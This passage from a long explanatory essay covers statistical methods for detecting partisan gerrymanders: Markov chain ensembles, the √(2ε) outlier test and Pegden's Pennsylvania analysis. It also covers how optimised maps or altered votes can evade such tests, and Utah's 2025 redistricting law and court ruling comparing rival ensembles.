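Analysts usually avoid this problem by running the chain until it has mixed, meaning that the current map no longer depends noticeably on the starting one. Nobody has proved how long this takes on a realistic map, so DeFord and colleagues rely on experiments. In these, tens of thousands of ReCom steps gave stable results on both Pennsylvania's roughly 9,000 precincts and the roughly 100,000 census blocks in their Virginia data. Chains that move one unit at a time mix far more slowly. After a million steps on a 100 × 100 grid, the outline of the starting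 map was still clearly visible.

Another method makes the maps exchangeable even if the chain has not mixed. *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* (Chikina, Frieze and colleagues, 2019) credits it to a 1989 paper by Besag and Clifford. The method needs a reversible chain, meaning one that behaves the same statistically whether it runs forwards or backwards in its stationary distribution. The analyst walks a fixed number of steps from the proposed map to a second map, then starts several separate walks of the same length from the second map and compares the proposed map with their end points. If the proposed map came from the stationary distribution, reversibility means that it is related to the second map in the same way as the end points are, so it is equally likely to hold any rank among them.

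### A test that starts from the proposed map

*Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2016) presents a simpler test that also avoids the mixing problem. The analyst starts a reversible chain at the proposed map, makes a long series of small random changes, and records the score after each one. The test flags the proposed map if its score is more extreme than nearly all the others.

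The idea is that if somebody has chosen the boundaries precinct by precinct to help one party, most random changes will reduce that party's advantage. If nobody drew the map to help a party, random changes are about as likely to raise its score as to lower it. This also applies where geography favours one party, because small changes to the boundaries don't change where people live.

The theorem applies when the starting map is drawn from the stationary distribution of a reversible chain and the chain runs for any fixed number of steps. The probability that the starting map is among the most extreme fraction ε of maps on the trajectory is then at most √(2ε). A map in the most extreme millionth (ε = 10⁻⁶) is therefore significant at about 0.0014. The result holds however slowly the chain mixes, and even if some legal maps cannot be reached from others.

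In the proof, p is the probability that a given map ranks in the most extreme fraction ε of a trajectory that starts from it, and q is the average of p over the stationary distribution. Because the chain is reversible, the steps before and after a map partway through a trajectory are like two independent trajectories that both start from that map. The map is therefore extreme in both directions with probability at least p², and the average of p² is at least q². A map that is extreme in both directions is among the most extreme fraction 2ε of the whole trajectory, and at most a fraction 2ε of the positions can be. So q² is at most 2ε, and q is at most √(2ε).

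The square root makes the test much weaker than an ordinary rank test, where ranking in the top millionth would give a p-value of about a millionth. Some loss of power is unavoidable, because there are reversible chains for which the starting state has the lowest score on a k-step trajectory with probability of about 1/√(2πk). For a million steps, that probability is 0.0004, some 400 times the p-value an ordinary rank test would give.

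### Pennsylvania's 2011 map

Pegden applied the test in a lawsuit over the congressional map that Pennsylvania's Republican legislature had adopted in 2011. In the 2012 election, Democratic candidates won 50.2% of the vote and five of the 18 seats. The defence could argue that Democrats won so few seats only because their voters were concentrated in cities.

In his expert report for the plaintiffs, *Pennsylvania's Congressional districting is an outlier*, Pegden (2017) started from the 2011 map and made about a trillion random changes. Each change moved one small area across a district boundary, provided the new map still satisfied the rules. He scored the maps by their mean-median difference, using votes from the 2010 US Senate race.

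He ran the test eight times with different rules. Some runs limited compactness by the total length of the district boundaries, and others by a measure that compares each district's area with its perimeter. He also varied the population tolerance between 2% and 1%, and in some runs he kept whole every county that the 2011 map had not split, or froze a district where minority voters were a majority. He set the compactness limits just loosely enough for the 2011 map to pass, so the comparison maps could be about as contorted as the 2011 map.

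In the first run, only 5.8 in every 10 billion maps were as biased as the 2011 map, which gives a p-value of 0.000034. Across the eight runs, the p-values ranged from 0.00000058 to 0.000051. In one run, the 2011 map was more biased than every other map on the trajectory.

Pegden concluded that it was mathematically impossible for political geography and the criteria he had considered to produce this result. If he meant any single map, that is a little too strong, because the theorem only limits how often a map from the distribution would do so badly. The theorem does rule out the defence that maps of Pennsylvania are typically this fragile because of where its voters live.

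The Republican leaders' expert, Wendy Tam Cho, objected that the chain had explored only maps close to the starting point and so couldn't have produced a representative sample. McCartan and Imai point out that the p-values don't require one, but the lack of one does limit what the test can show. Chikina and colleagues had already noted that several districts seemed to be in roughly their original positions after a trillion steps, and that their method could not estimate how many seats each party would win on a typical map. Jowei Chen, another expert for the plaintiffs, generated two sets of 500 maps from scratch to address the question of seats. Cho criticised that analysis because his algorithm had no stated target distribution. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the map in January 2018.

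One drawback of the √(2ε) test is that a single p-value combines how unusual the map is with how sure the analyst can be of it. The 2019 paper by Chikina and colleagues separates the two. It defines an (ε, α)-outlier as a map whose probability of ranking in the most extreme fraction ε of a random trajectory is among the highest fraction α of all maps. The analyst runs m independent trajectories from the proposed map. If the map is not an (ε, α)-outlier, the probability that it ranks in the most extreme ε on every one of them is at most

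(2ε/α)^(m/2)

With ε = 10⁻⁶, α = 0.001 and ten trajectories, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. An analyst who saw this result could say with near certainty that the map was among the most fragile 0.1%. This figure does not measure how often the test catches biased maps. That depends mainly on the choice of score, according to Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025) in *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*.

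### Ranking by seats or by another score

Ratliff and colleagues tested whether their four metrics work better when judged against an ensemble than against fixed limits. They looked at where each of the 18 enacted maps fell among its 20,000 neutral maps, on each metric and on the number of Democratic seats. ReCom took less than two hours to draw each set of neutral maps.

Each enacted map was an outlier on the efficiency gap, the declination and the GEO scores exactly when it was an outlier on the seat count. The mean-median difference gave a different result for four maps. Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map was an outlier on every metric except this one. The maps for the lower chambers of Pennsylvania and Michigan and the upper chamber of Texas were outliers only on this metric, and according to the paper, nobody has claimed that they are gerrymandered.

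A reference ensemble corrects for a state's geography, but it can't make a score useful if the score has little to do with the underlying quantity. The three metrics that worked gave no information beyond the seat count, which is easier to understand. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that a histogram of seats has only a few bars in a small state, but they suspect that the finer scale of the other metrics is partly meaningless precision.

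Pegden's test flagged the 2011 map on the same metric that missed it here. The two analyses used different elections and reference distributions and measured different things, so their results need not agree. Pegden showed that the score becomes less extreme when the boundaries move slightly, which can happen even if many quite different maps of the state have similar scores. Chikina and colleagues had chosen the metric to detect such changes, and they stressed that they were not assuming that an extreme value implies gerrymandering. They advised against using the seat count in this test because moving a seat from one party to the other takes many small changes.

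### What a rejection means

A small p-value is evidence only that the map did not come from the reference distribution. We already know that, since legislators don't draw maps by cutting random spanning trees. The result is informative because of which score is extreme. If the ensemble follows the same legal rules as the map, and the map still gives one party more seats than 99.9% of the sample, then those rules and the state's geography are a poor explanation for the extra seats.

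Partisan intent is one explanation for an outlier, but the mapmakers may have followed a legitimate aim that the analyst left out, such as protecting incumbents of both parties or keeping a community together. Pegden regarded the fragility of the 2011 map as strong evidence of intent and supported this by repeating the test under different rules. That was a sensible precaution, but it only covers the alternatives he thought to include.

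A rank also doesn't measure the size of an advantage. If nearly all neutral maps have almost the same score, a map can be more extreme than all of them by a trivial amount. Pegden dealt with this by reporting that the bias fell by half or more after the random changes. Courts also have to decide how extreme a map must be before they reject it. In 2019, the US Supreme Court considered evidence of this kind and held 5–4 that federal courts could not decide how much of an outlier is too much, though state courts have continued to use such evidence.

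A map that passes an outlier test is not unusual on the one score tested, but it may still be unfair or drawn with a partisan aim. A mapmaker might give one party a few extra seats and stay within the normal range.

### Can the sampler get stuck?

All of this assumes that the sampler works. *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (Gold, 2026) proves that a reversible version of ReCom can stall for an exponentially long time if it starts from certain maps. This version leaves the map unchanged whenever the random tree has no balanced cut.

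Gold constructs maps with three districts on a square grid. When the chain merges any two neighbouring districts, they form two large blocks joined by a long, narrow ladder, with a third block attached to the middle. No block is large enough to be a district by itself, so a balanced cut has to run lengthwise along part of the ladder and leave one rail on each side. Any rung in the tree connects the two rails, and removing one link can cut only one rung. If the tree has at least two rungs in each half of the ladder, no balanced cut exists.

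A random tree almost always has that many. On a ladder 2m + 1 units long, with m even, a random tree allows a balanced cut with probability at most 2(8/9)^(m/2). This bound is about one in 65,000 for m = 200 and less than one in 8 billion for m = 400. DeFord and colleagues had conjectured that ReCom mixes rapidly on grids. Gold's result shows that the reversible version does not mix rapidly, at least in the technical sense, which covers every possible starting map.

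This worst case may never arise in practice. Analysts choose their own starting maps and can easily notice when a map has stopped changing. Other researchers have proved that a random tree on an ordinary rectangular grid has a reasonable chance of a balanced cut. Gold does not settle whether a chain that starts from a typical map would ever reach a bad one. The bad maps' boundaries are not especially long, so the method's preference for compact maps may not rule them out.

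A chain that moves freely among some maps but never reaches others would be harder to notice. McCartan and Imai cite theoretical work suggesting that even ReCom's large steps may not connect all legal maps when the population limit is realistic. Their own sampler doesn't need to move from map to map, but its accuracy is guaranteed only as the sample grows without limit. The √(2ε) test remains valid even if the chain stalls or can't reach some maps, provided the chain is reversible. If the chain stalls at the proposed map, every comparison is a tie and the test doesn't flag the map.

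## How an optimised map can pass an ensemble test

Comparing a map with an ensemble corrects for a state's geography, but the comparison still ends in a pass mark. Suppose a metric counts in favour of party A, and an analyst flags any map above the 95th percentile of the ensemble. Let F(t) be the share of neutral maps that score t or less. A proposed map x then passes if F(m(x)) ≤ 0.95, which means

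m(x) ≤ F⁻¹(0.95)

Once the ensemble exists, the right-hand side is a single number. A mapmaker can calculate it in advance, since the software is free and an ensemble takes only hours to build. They can then search for the best map within that limit using the same short-burst search that got past the fixed limits, changing only the threshold from 0.08 to F⁻¹(0.95).

This argument follows from the definition of a percentile, but its consequences for the states Ratliff and colleagues studied have to be inferred, because they ran their search only against fixed limits. In Texas, where neutral efficiency gaps ran from about −0.10 to 0.075 (positive values favour the Democrats), a limit at any percentile would be stricter on a Democratic mapmaker than the fixed limit of 0.08. A Republican mapmaker might gain some room, because the lower limit could be as low as −0.10, depending on how many neutral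 maps score below −0.08. With equal turnout, the extra room would be worth at most about 0.7 of a seat. In Pennsylvania's lower chamber, where neutral maps almost never score above zero, the 95th percentile would be at or below zero. That limit would be much stricter on Democrats than 0.08 and might well lower the maximum of 98 seats, which the fixed limit left unchanged.

### What the limit protects depends on the score

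If a map's score is the number of seats a party wins, a percentile limit directly caps how many seats the mapmaker can gain. Esmaeili, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2022) note in *Implications of Distance over Redistricting Maps* that, if people vote as they did in 2016, North Carolina's 13 congressional districts can be drawn so that either party wins ten. According to Brubach, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020), in *Meddling Metrics*, nine Republican seats is an ordinary result for the state and ten is an outlier. A ban on outliers would therefore let a Republican mapmaker take nine seats but not ten.

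The cap is tight when neutral maps give similar results. Herschlag, Ravier and Mattingly (2017), in *Evaluating Partisan Gerrymandering in Wisconsin*, drew 19,184 maps of the state's 99-seat Assembly. For a given election, the number of Republican seats mostly stayed within a range of three to five seats, and including the rare maps widened that range only to about ten. By comparison, the unrestricted search in Michigan's 110-seat lower chamber found maps that would give Republicans anywhere from 51 to 78 seats.

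Where neutral results vary more, the cap may allow almost any result. Brubach and colleagues studied a toy state of 25 voters on a 5 × 5 grid, which has 4,006 possible maps with five equal districts. They tested all 3,268,760 ways to place 15 supporters of one party and 10 of the other, and banned any seat count that occurred on fewer than 2% of the maps. In about half of the arrangements, winning all five seats was not an outlier, so the majority party could take every seat with 60% of the vote without breaking the rule. When they gave one party 20 of the 25 voters, many arrangements also made a proportional result possible but so rare that a ban could forbid it.

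Other scores correlate with seat counts among sampled maps, but may not among optimised ones. The efficiency gap, the declination and the GEO scores identified the same outliers as the seat count did among 18 enacted maps. That is good evidence about similar maps. But a mapmaker who maximises seats subject to a limit on one of these scores is looking for maps that win many seats without exceeding the limit, and a neutral ensemble is unlikely to contain many of them. A percentile limit would probably still reduce the mapmaker's gain, because maps with more extreme seat counts also had more extreme scores in the searches that Ratliff and colleagues ran. An analyst can't determine the size of that reduction from the ensemble, and would have to search for the map that wins the most seats within the limit, as a mapmaker would.

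There is little reason to expect the mean-median difference to offer any protection. In some of DeFord and Veomett's results, the maps with the most Democratic seats scored on average as less of a Democratic gerrymander than the maps with fewer. A mapmaker can maximise seats and still find plenty of maps that score near the middle of the ensemble.

### Choosing among neutral maps

A mapmaker doesn't even need a search. Suppose someone draws n neutral maps independently and keeps the one that is best for party A. Replace each map's score by its percentile in the reference distribution, written as a number between 0 and 1. If ties are rare, each percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. All n of them fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the expected percentile of the best map is

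∫₀¹ (1 − uⁿ) du = n / (n + 1)

The best of 19 maps drawn from the ensemble is at the 95th percentile on average, and the best of 99 is at the 99th. A mapmaker who needs to stay below the 95th percentile can throw away the maps above it and keep the best of the rest. With 100 draws, about 95 maps remain, and the best of these is at about the 94th percentile on average.

Every map in the batch is drawn from the reference distribution, and partisanship enters only when the mapmaker chooses one. An outlier test can't distinguish the chosen map from one that reached the 94th percentile by luck. Brubach and colleagues list this freedom to choose among non-outlier maps as one of the features of an outlier ban that can be manipulated. Its effect again depends on the spread of neutral results. In the Wisconsin Assembly, it might be worth two or three seats.

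One remedy is to choose the map at random. After a state court struck down North Carolina's legislative districts in 2019, the legislature used a lottery machine to choose among maps that Jowei Chen, an expert witness in the case, had generated by computer. *How Does Partisan Gerrymandering Affect Voter Participation?* (Chen, 2024) describes how the state House held several drawings and combined the winning maps into a base map for 57 districts in 28 counties. The state Senate randomly selected one of Chen's five most compact maps, according to Facing South's *When will North Carolina get fair election districts?* (2019).

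If officials accept whatever map the machine produces, the expected percentile falls back to the 50th among the maps in the machine, but someone still has to choose those maps. Facing South quotes an initial analysis that found the Senate maps "still biased toward Republicans" on average. Princeton Election Consortium's *All pain, whose gain?* raised the same concern about the House maps and warned that drawing from a biased set can't produce a fair result.

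### How often a test catches biased maps

Clark and colleagues measured the power of the (ε, α) outlier test, meaning the probability that it flags a map it should flag. The test starts several random trajectories from the proposed map.

They first made biased maps of North Carolina's 13 congressional districts, using votes from the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. For each of five metrics and each party, they ran 50,000 ReCom steps that pushed the metric in the party's favour. They did this both with short bursts of five steps and with a form of hill-climbing that always accepts a better-scoring map and sometimes accepts a worse one, with a probability that shrinks as the drop in score grows. Both methods usually reached similar extremes, but short bursts often reached them sooner. With the 2016 votes, the efficiency gap reached 0.25 or more, over three times the limit of 0.08 that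 Stephanopoulos and McGhee had suggested.

Clark and colleagues then took 100 random maps from each biased run and tested them on the same metric that guided the run. Each test used 32 trajectories of 200,000 small changes. A map was an outlier on a trajectory if it outscored more than 99.9% of the maps on that trajectory. At a 5% significance level, their formula flags a map that is an outlier on at least 16 of the 32 trajectories.

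| Metric | What it measures | Share of biased maps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan Gini | how differently the map treats the two parties, averaged over all vote shares | 98% |
| Efficiency gap | difference in wasted votes | 76% |
| Mean-median difference | median minus mean vote share | 62% |
| Safe seats | districts that a party is very unlikely to lose | 10% |
| Partisan bias | seats beyond half that a party would win with half of the vote | 0.5% |

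Only the choice of metric had a significant effect. The party and the election year made little difference, and the test caught no more maps with trajectories longer than about 10,000 changes than with shorter ones. It falsely flagged 2% of unbiased maps when using the efficiency gap and none when using the other metrics.

Clark and colleagues suggest that the test did badly on safe seats and partisan bias because these metrics can take only a few values. Their procedure makes this worse by counting ties in the map's favour. If a map keeps the same number of safe seats through the first 200 changes, it can no longer beat more than 99.9% of the maps in a trajectory of 200,000 changes. This weakness matters because safe seats come closer than the other four metrics to what a gerrymanderer wants. The test did best on partisan Gini, but that metric measures symmetry, so a lopsided map can have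 a perfect score.

The figures could understate or overstate how well the test detects real gerrymanders. Clark and colleagues sampled maps from every stage of each run, including the early steps. One of their Democratic runs needed about 21,000 of its 50,000 steps to reach its highest efficiency gap, so some of the maps that the test missed may not have been very biased. Their formula is also cautious. Chikina and colleagues give an exact version of the bound, under which 11 outlying trajectories out of 32 would be enough. But Clark and colleagues warn that their maps are substantially more biased than real gerrymanders, which are presumably harder to detect.

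A bigger limitation is that the simulation didn't model a mapmaker who was trying to pass the test. Each run maximised the same score that the test then measured. Someone who knew about the test would maximise seats while keeping the tested score ordinary, and the 98% power doesn't measure how often the test would catch that person.

### Changing the votes instead of the map

Even a test that ranks maps by seats depends on votes from a past election, and a party has some influence over how its supporters vote. Brubach and colleagues model this as a four-round game. The party with a majority of seats draws a map, everyone votes, the party that won draws a new map, and everyone votes again. The rules ban any map whose seat count is an outlier according to the most recent votes.

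Their simplest example has nine voters on a 3 × 3 grid, with blue voters in the top row and red voters in the other two rows. There are ten ways to divide the grid into three districts of three. Red wins all three seats if the districts are the columns, and two seats on each of the other nine maps. The ban therefore rules out the columns at any threshold above 10%.

Suppose red starts with the rows as districts and asks two of its supporters to vote blue in the first election:

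| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | blue | blue | blue |
| Middle row | red | red, votes blue | red |
| Bottom row | red | red, votes blue | red |

Red still wins the middle and bottom rows by two votes to one, so the false votes lose it no seats. But in the voting record, the middle column is entirely blue. The columns appear to give red two seats, as most other maps do, and red can legally adopt them. In the next election red's supporters vote sincerely, and red wins all three seats. Blue can't prevent this by having its own middle voter switch to red, because the column would still appear blue by two votes to one. Over the two elections red wins five seats instead of four, and Brubach and colleagues show that it can do so from any legal starting map.

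On the 5 × 5 grids, they looked for similar tricks wherever the ban prevented the majority party from winning every seat. A simple search found one in most cases. In fewer than 200,000 arrangements, about 6% of the total, the ban held the majority party to four seats and the search found no way round it.

They also tried the idea on North Carolina's 2016 votes, starting from the retired judges' map and aiming for the legislature's 2016 map. When they changed every Republican vote in one district of the judges' map to a Democratic vote, Republicans still won nine seats on that map. With the changed votes, the 2016 map also appeared to give Republicans nine seats instead of ten, so it was no longer an outlier among 7,319 sampled maps.

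This version assumes that Democrats vote sincerely and don't react. It also assumes that a party can get all its supporters in a district to vote for the other side, which Brubach and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They say hacked voting machines are perhaps the only close real-world equivalent, and that investigators might not suspect a party of adding votes for its opponent. In a milder version, which seems more plausible, a party could let turnout fall by spending less on getting its supporters to vote in places where a weak result would make its preferred map look normal.

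### More elections and finer scores

Brubach and colleagues suggest using votes from several elections, which would be harder to manipulate. Races for governor or the US Senate could be especially useful because the whole state votes as one unit, so a party that gives votes away risks losing the office.

Testing a map with votes from several elections also helps detect ordinary gerrymandering, as Wisconsin shows. In the 2012 Assembly election the statewide vote was close to even, and Republicans won 60 seats. *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020) gives 55 as the most common result in the ensemble. In 2014 Republicans did better and won 63 seats, which was in the middle of the ensemble's range. An analyst who had only the 2014 votes would have passed the same map that was flagged using the 2012 votes. Even elections with similar totals can give different test results. The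 2012 US House votes were similar to the Assembly votes in statewide share and expected number of seats, but with those votes the map looked typical.

Herschlag and colleagues dealt with this in Wisconsin by shifting each election's votes by the same amount in every district, so that the Republican share ranged from 45% to 55%. As that share fell from 51% to 48%, Republicans still won about 60 seats under the enacted map, but would have won fewer under most neutral maps. They compare the enacted map to a firewall that protects the majority when it is at risk. Averaged over a range of shifts around an even split, the enacted map was more of an outlier than 99% of the ensemble for each of the three Assembly elections they used.

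An average over many elections is still one number with a percentile, and a mapmaker can optimise against it. But it better measures what a gerrymanderer wants, which is to win seats in future elections. A map that is typical of the ensemble at every plausible vote share has little partisan advantage.

An analyst can also compare maps district by district instead of counting seats. In North Carolina, Herschlag and colleagues ranked the 13 districts on each map from most Republican to most Democratic, then compared each position with the same position in the ensemble. On the legislature's maps, the tenth district in this order had fewer Democrats than in nearly every neutral map and the eleventh had more, the pattern expected from packing and cracking. Most districts on the judges' map were in the middle half of the ensemble. This comparison is hard to evade because moving Democrats out of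 one district puts them in another. If every position must stay within its normal range, a mapmaker can change the winner only in positions where that range includes 50%.

With 13 comparisons, though, many neutral maps will fail at least one. Herschlag and colleagues also combine the deviations into a single index, and the legislature's maps were more extreme on it than every map in the ensemble. A limit on the index would give the mapmaker back some freedom, because they could use up the permitted deviation in the few districts near 50% and keep the others typical.

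Esmaeili and colleagues use no vote data. For every pair of precincts, they calculate the probability that a sampled map puts both in the same district, then measure how far a proposed map is from these probabilities. The gerrymandered maps they examined, from North Carolina and Pennsylvania, were all at or above the 99th percentile of distance, and the maps proposed or adopted to replace them were much closer. False vote data can't affect this distance. But the distance has no direct connection with seats, and nobody had optimised those maps to keep it small. A mapmaker could search for the map that wins the most seats within a given distance.

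### Testing the map's neighbours

The test that starts from the proposed map checks whether nearly all nearby maps are worse for the party, which would be a sign of hill-climbing. Herschlag and colleagues ran an informal version in North Carolina with about 2,500 nearby maps for each plan. The legislature's two maps had a much higher index than their neighbours, while the judges' map had an index in the middle of its neighbours' range. A defender of a map that stands out like this could say that many maps just like it exist outside the explored area. *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* accepts that nobody can strictly rule this out, but still considers such a map very strong evidence of a partisan choice.

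The trace is there only if the mapmaker searched until reaching a peak, a map that scores better than its neighbours. The best of 19 neutral draws needn't be a peak, so this test will often pass it. A mapmaker who does search could stop before the peak, or penalise maps whose score drops after small changes. The √(2ε) theorem doesn't rule out such misses, because it only limits false alarms.

Mapmakers also choose where the test begins, because analysts have to start from the map they are judging. In principle, a mapmaker could submit one of the maps Gold constructed, which reversible ReCom almost never leaves. Gold's example divides a 264 × 264 grid into three districts with long, thin arms wrapped round one another, and districts of that shape would attract attention in any real state. The result also applies only to ReCom, and the courtroom test in Pennsylvania used a different method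 that moved one small area at a time.

### Keeping the score secret

An evaluator could refuse to reveal which score it will use until the mapmaker has submitted a map. This prevents a search aimed at that exact score, but a mapmaker can guess the likely candidates and keep all of them within the normal range, much as some of the extreme Pennsylvania maps met all four fixed limits. Secrecy also works poorly for redistricting because commissions need to know what standard they have to meet. A court that strikes down a map also has to explain why, so the secret would last for one case at most.

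Votes cast after a map is drawn may be the closest practical substitute. Wisconsin adopted its Assembly map in 2011, and Herschlag and colleagues tested it only on later elections. Mapmakers can forecast votes fairly well, but they can't fit a map to the exact results of a future election, and no party can plant false votes in an election after learning which map its opponents will draw. But nobody can run the test until voters have used the map in at least one election.

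## Who chooses the reference set: Utah in 2025

The mapmakers in the previous section were judged against an ensemble someone else had built. In October 2025, Utah's legislature adopted a congressional map and, on the same day, wrote the rules for the ensemble used to judge it. The law also set two fixed limits, so the lawsuit that followed involved both kinds of test on the same maps.

Utah has four seats in the US House. Democrats win about a third of the statewide vote, and many of their voters live close together in Salt Lake County. In 2018, Utahns passed Proposition 4, an initiative that bans maps that "purposefully or unduly" favour a party. It also ranks the criteria a map has to follow. Equal population and federal law come first, followed in order by keeping cities and counties whole, compactness, contiguity and several others. Mapmakers must check for favouritism using the best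 available statistical methods, "including measures of partisan symmetry".

The legislature repealed the initiative in 2020, and its 2021 map divided Salt Lake County among all four districts. Republicans won every seat in 2022 and 2024 (Bloomberg Government, *Utah Supreme Court Rejects GOP Bid to Halt New Congressional Map*, 2026). In August 2025, Judge Dianna Gibson, of a state trial court, struck down the repeal and blocked the map. The legislature responded on 6 October with one bill that adopted a new map, Map C, and another, S.B. 1011, that set out how to test a congressional map for favouritism. The plaintiffs, who included the League of Women Voters of Utah, submitted two maps of their own.

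### Three tests in one law

The Utah State Legislature's *Redistricting Standards* (2025), the enrolled text of S.B. 1011, measures votes with a single index, each party's average share in the last three elections for president, governor, attorney general, state treasurer and state auditor.

The partisan bias test uses the index to simulate a tied election:

1. Subtract 50% from the majority party's statewide share.
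2. Subtract the result from that party's share in every district.
3. Count the seats each party would win with the adjusted shares. In a state with an even number of seats, the map passes only if the parties win equal numbers.

Under the mean-median test, a map fails if a party's median district share is more than two percentage points from its statewide average.

The ensemble analysis has more steps:

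1. Generate at least 4,000 maps by sequential Monte Carlo, the approach that builds many maps in parallel, so that they reflect "legal and geometric criteria".
2. On each map, rank the districts from worst to best for one party, and average that party's share at each rank across the ensemble.
3. Calculate how far each map, including the proposed one, departs from those averages. The law calls this the ranked marginal deviation (RMD):

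RMD = √[ (1/k) × Σ (vᵢ − v̄ᵢ)² ]

Here k is the number of districts, vᵢ is the party's share in the district at rank i, and v̄ᵢ is the ensemble's average at that rank.

4. Fail the proposed map if its RMD is greater than that of 95% of the ensemble.
5. Remove every map that fails the partisan bias test, and fail the proposed map if its RMD is greater than that of 95% of the maps that remain.

A map that passed the ensemble analysis counted as not "purposefully" favouring a party unless there was clear and convincing evidence of purpose. A map that passed the partisan bias test, the second ensemble comparison and the mean-median test counted as not "unduly" favouring a party. Courts had to base any review of partisan favouritism on the results of these tests.

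The two fixed limits work strangely in a state as lopsided as Utah. Suppose Republicans have 66% of the statewide vote and turnout is equal everywhere. Here are two possible maps:

| | One Democratic seat | No Democratic seat |
|---|---|---|
| Republican share by district | 44%, 71%, 73%, 76% | 56%, 62%, 72%, 74% |
| Shares in a simulated tie (16 points lower) | 28%, 55%, 57%, 60% | 40%, 46%, 56%, 58% |
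| Republican seats in a simulated tie | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Partisan bias test | fails | passes |
| Median minus mean | 6 points | 1 point |
| Mean-median test | fails | passes |

Under both tests, the map with a Democratic seat counts as a Republican gerrymander. To pass the partisan bias test, a mapmaker has to spread Democrats over two districts, so that they would win both in a tied election. Republicans usually win real elections by more than 20 points, so Democrats then win neither district. DeFord and colleagues described this problem for the mean-median difference in 2021, and experts now call it the Utah paradox.

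### Four ensembles and their rules

In the Utah Third Judicial District Court's *Ruling and Order* (2025), issued on 10 November, Gibson compared the ensembles that each side's experts had used. Jowei Chen, who had also testified in the Pennsylvania and North Carolina cases, built one for the plaintiffs. Sean Trende, the elections analyst who drew Map C, and Michael Barber, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, built others for the legislature. Trende also used 6,000 maps from the ALARM Project, a group of researchers at Harvard and elsewhere that includes McCartan and Imai.

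| Ensemble | Maps | Share with four Republican seats | Main faults, according to the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 10,000 | 0.07% (7 maps) | none |
| Trende, base set | 100,000 | 40% | too many county divisions, sprawling or broken districts |
| Barber | 50,000 | about half | no limit on dividing Salt Lake County |
| ALARM | 6,000 | 55% | followed the 2020 law instead of Proposition 4 |

All four ensembles were for the same state, and each came from an algorithm that ignored votes. The differences came largely from how the programmers translated the legal criteria into code.

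County boundaries seem to have mattered most. Salt Lake County has too many people for one district, so every map has to divide it. If a map splits the county between two districts, one can include most of the Democratic areas in the north, but if it splits the county among all four, Republican voters from elsewhere can outnumber the Democrats in each.

Barber programmed his algorithm to avoid splitting counties, but he left Salt Lake County out of the definition of a county. The algorithm could therefore keep the other 28 counties whole by running the boundaries through that one. About 64% of his maps divided it among four districts and 34% among three. Fewer than 2% divided it between two, the minimum needed for equal population. Barber's first report did not mention the exception. He later said it was intentional and acknowledged knowing that Salt Lake County was the only county with a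 large concentration of Democratic voters.

Trende's program ignored the boundaries of several counties, including Salt Lake County. Maps in his base set most often had eight county divisions, whereas every map in Chen's ensemble had three. In Trende's ensembles, maps with more divisions were less likely to contain a Democratic district. Chen explained that districts drawn without regard to county lines mix voters from different places and so resemble the state as a whole, which is heavily Republican.

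The pattern for compactness was similar. On a standard measure, every map in the middle 95% of Trende's ensemble was less compact than every map in the middle 95% of Chen's, and the less compact maps had fewer Democratic districts. Trende replied that Chen's maps were "too compact for what real people were thinking". An ensemble of unusually compact maps could indeed be a poor guide to what a conscientious person would draw. But Proposition 4 requires compactness "to the greatest extent practicable", and Trende testified that he had not known this standard applied to compactness.

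Nearly half of the maps in the base set had at least one non-contiguous district, although Trende's report described them all as contiguous. This error also favoured Republicans, but it explains little of the gap. Republicans won all four seats on 75% of the maps where every district was non-contiguous, and on 34.5% of the maps where none was. Removing every map with a non-contiguous district would therefore leave the base set far closer to Barber's ensemble than to Chen's.

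The ALARM researchers had built their maps in 2021 to follow the law that replaced Proposition 4, which included a preference for preserving the cores of earlier districts. This preference is awkward in a reference distribution because, if someone drew the old districts to help a party, an ensemble that preserves their cores will make some of that help look normal.

The choice of votes can also change the baseline. In DeFord and colleagues' Utah sample, which used votes more favourable to Republicans, fewer than 6% of the maps had a Democratic seat.

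A set of individually reasonable rules can still be biased if the programmer sees their partisan effects while choosing them. Trende built a second, "restricted" ensemble to keep impassable mountains and lakes from dividing a district, and he consulted partisan data as he refined the restrictions. The plaintiffs' side was open to a similar suspicion because, according to the Utah State Legislature's *Legislative Defendants' Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, Chen had generated further sets of Utah maps that he did not produce in the case.

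### Removing maps from the ensemble

The second ensemble comparison in S.B. 1011 allowed a fixed limit to change the reference set. The figures in the court's ruling show how much difference this made:

| Ensemble | Maps with a Democratic seat removed | Maps with four Republican seats removed | Four-seat maps among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 9,988 of 9,993 | 1 of 7 | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Trende, base set | 89% | 14% | 84% |
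| ALARM | 95% | 7% | 96% |

Barber's ensemble changed in the same way. About half of his maps originally had a Democratic seat, but after the removal, 93.5% of the remaining maps gave Republicans all four seats. Chen called the partisan bias test "essentially just a filter" for whether a map has a Democratic district.

The Utah State Legislature defended the removal by arguing that maps that fail the bias test are illegal, so a lawful map shouldn't have to resemble them. Analysts routinely exclude illegal maps, such as those with unequal populations, but they can check population without knowing how anybody voted. The bias test depends on votes, and it removes maps based on the property that the ensemble is supposed to measure. Barber testified that he had never removed maps from an ensemble because of a partisan score, only to enforce criteria such as limits on county splits.

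The removal can also leave too few maps for a useful test. The minimum of 4,000 maps applied only before the removal, and just 11 of Chen's 10,000 would have remained after it. A proposed map would have to exceed all 11 to exceed 95% of them, and even then its rank p-value would be 1/12, or about 0.08, which is weak evidence.

The removed maps were often the ones that followed the other criteria best. In Trende's ensembles, maps with fewer county divisions, more compact districts or fewer broken districts were more likely to fail the bias test. Someone who began with the neutral criteria and then applied S.B. 1011 would therefore have had to discard most of the maps that were best by those criteria.

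### The legislature's case

The legislature argued that it was carrying out Proposition 4. The initiative refers to "measures of partisan symmetry" without defining them, and Gibson had written in the August ruling that the legislature kept some discretion over which methods were best. The bill's sponsor, Senator Brady Brammer, presented it as a way to give courts a clear definition.

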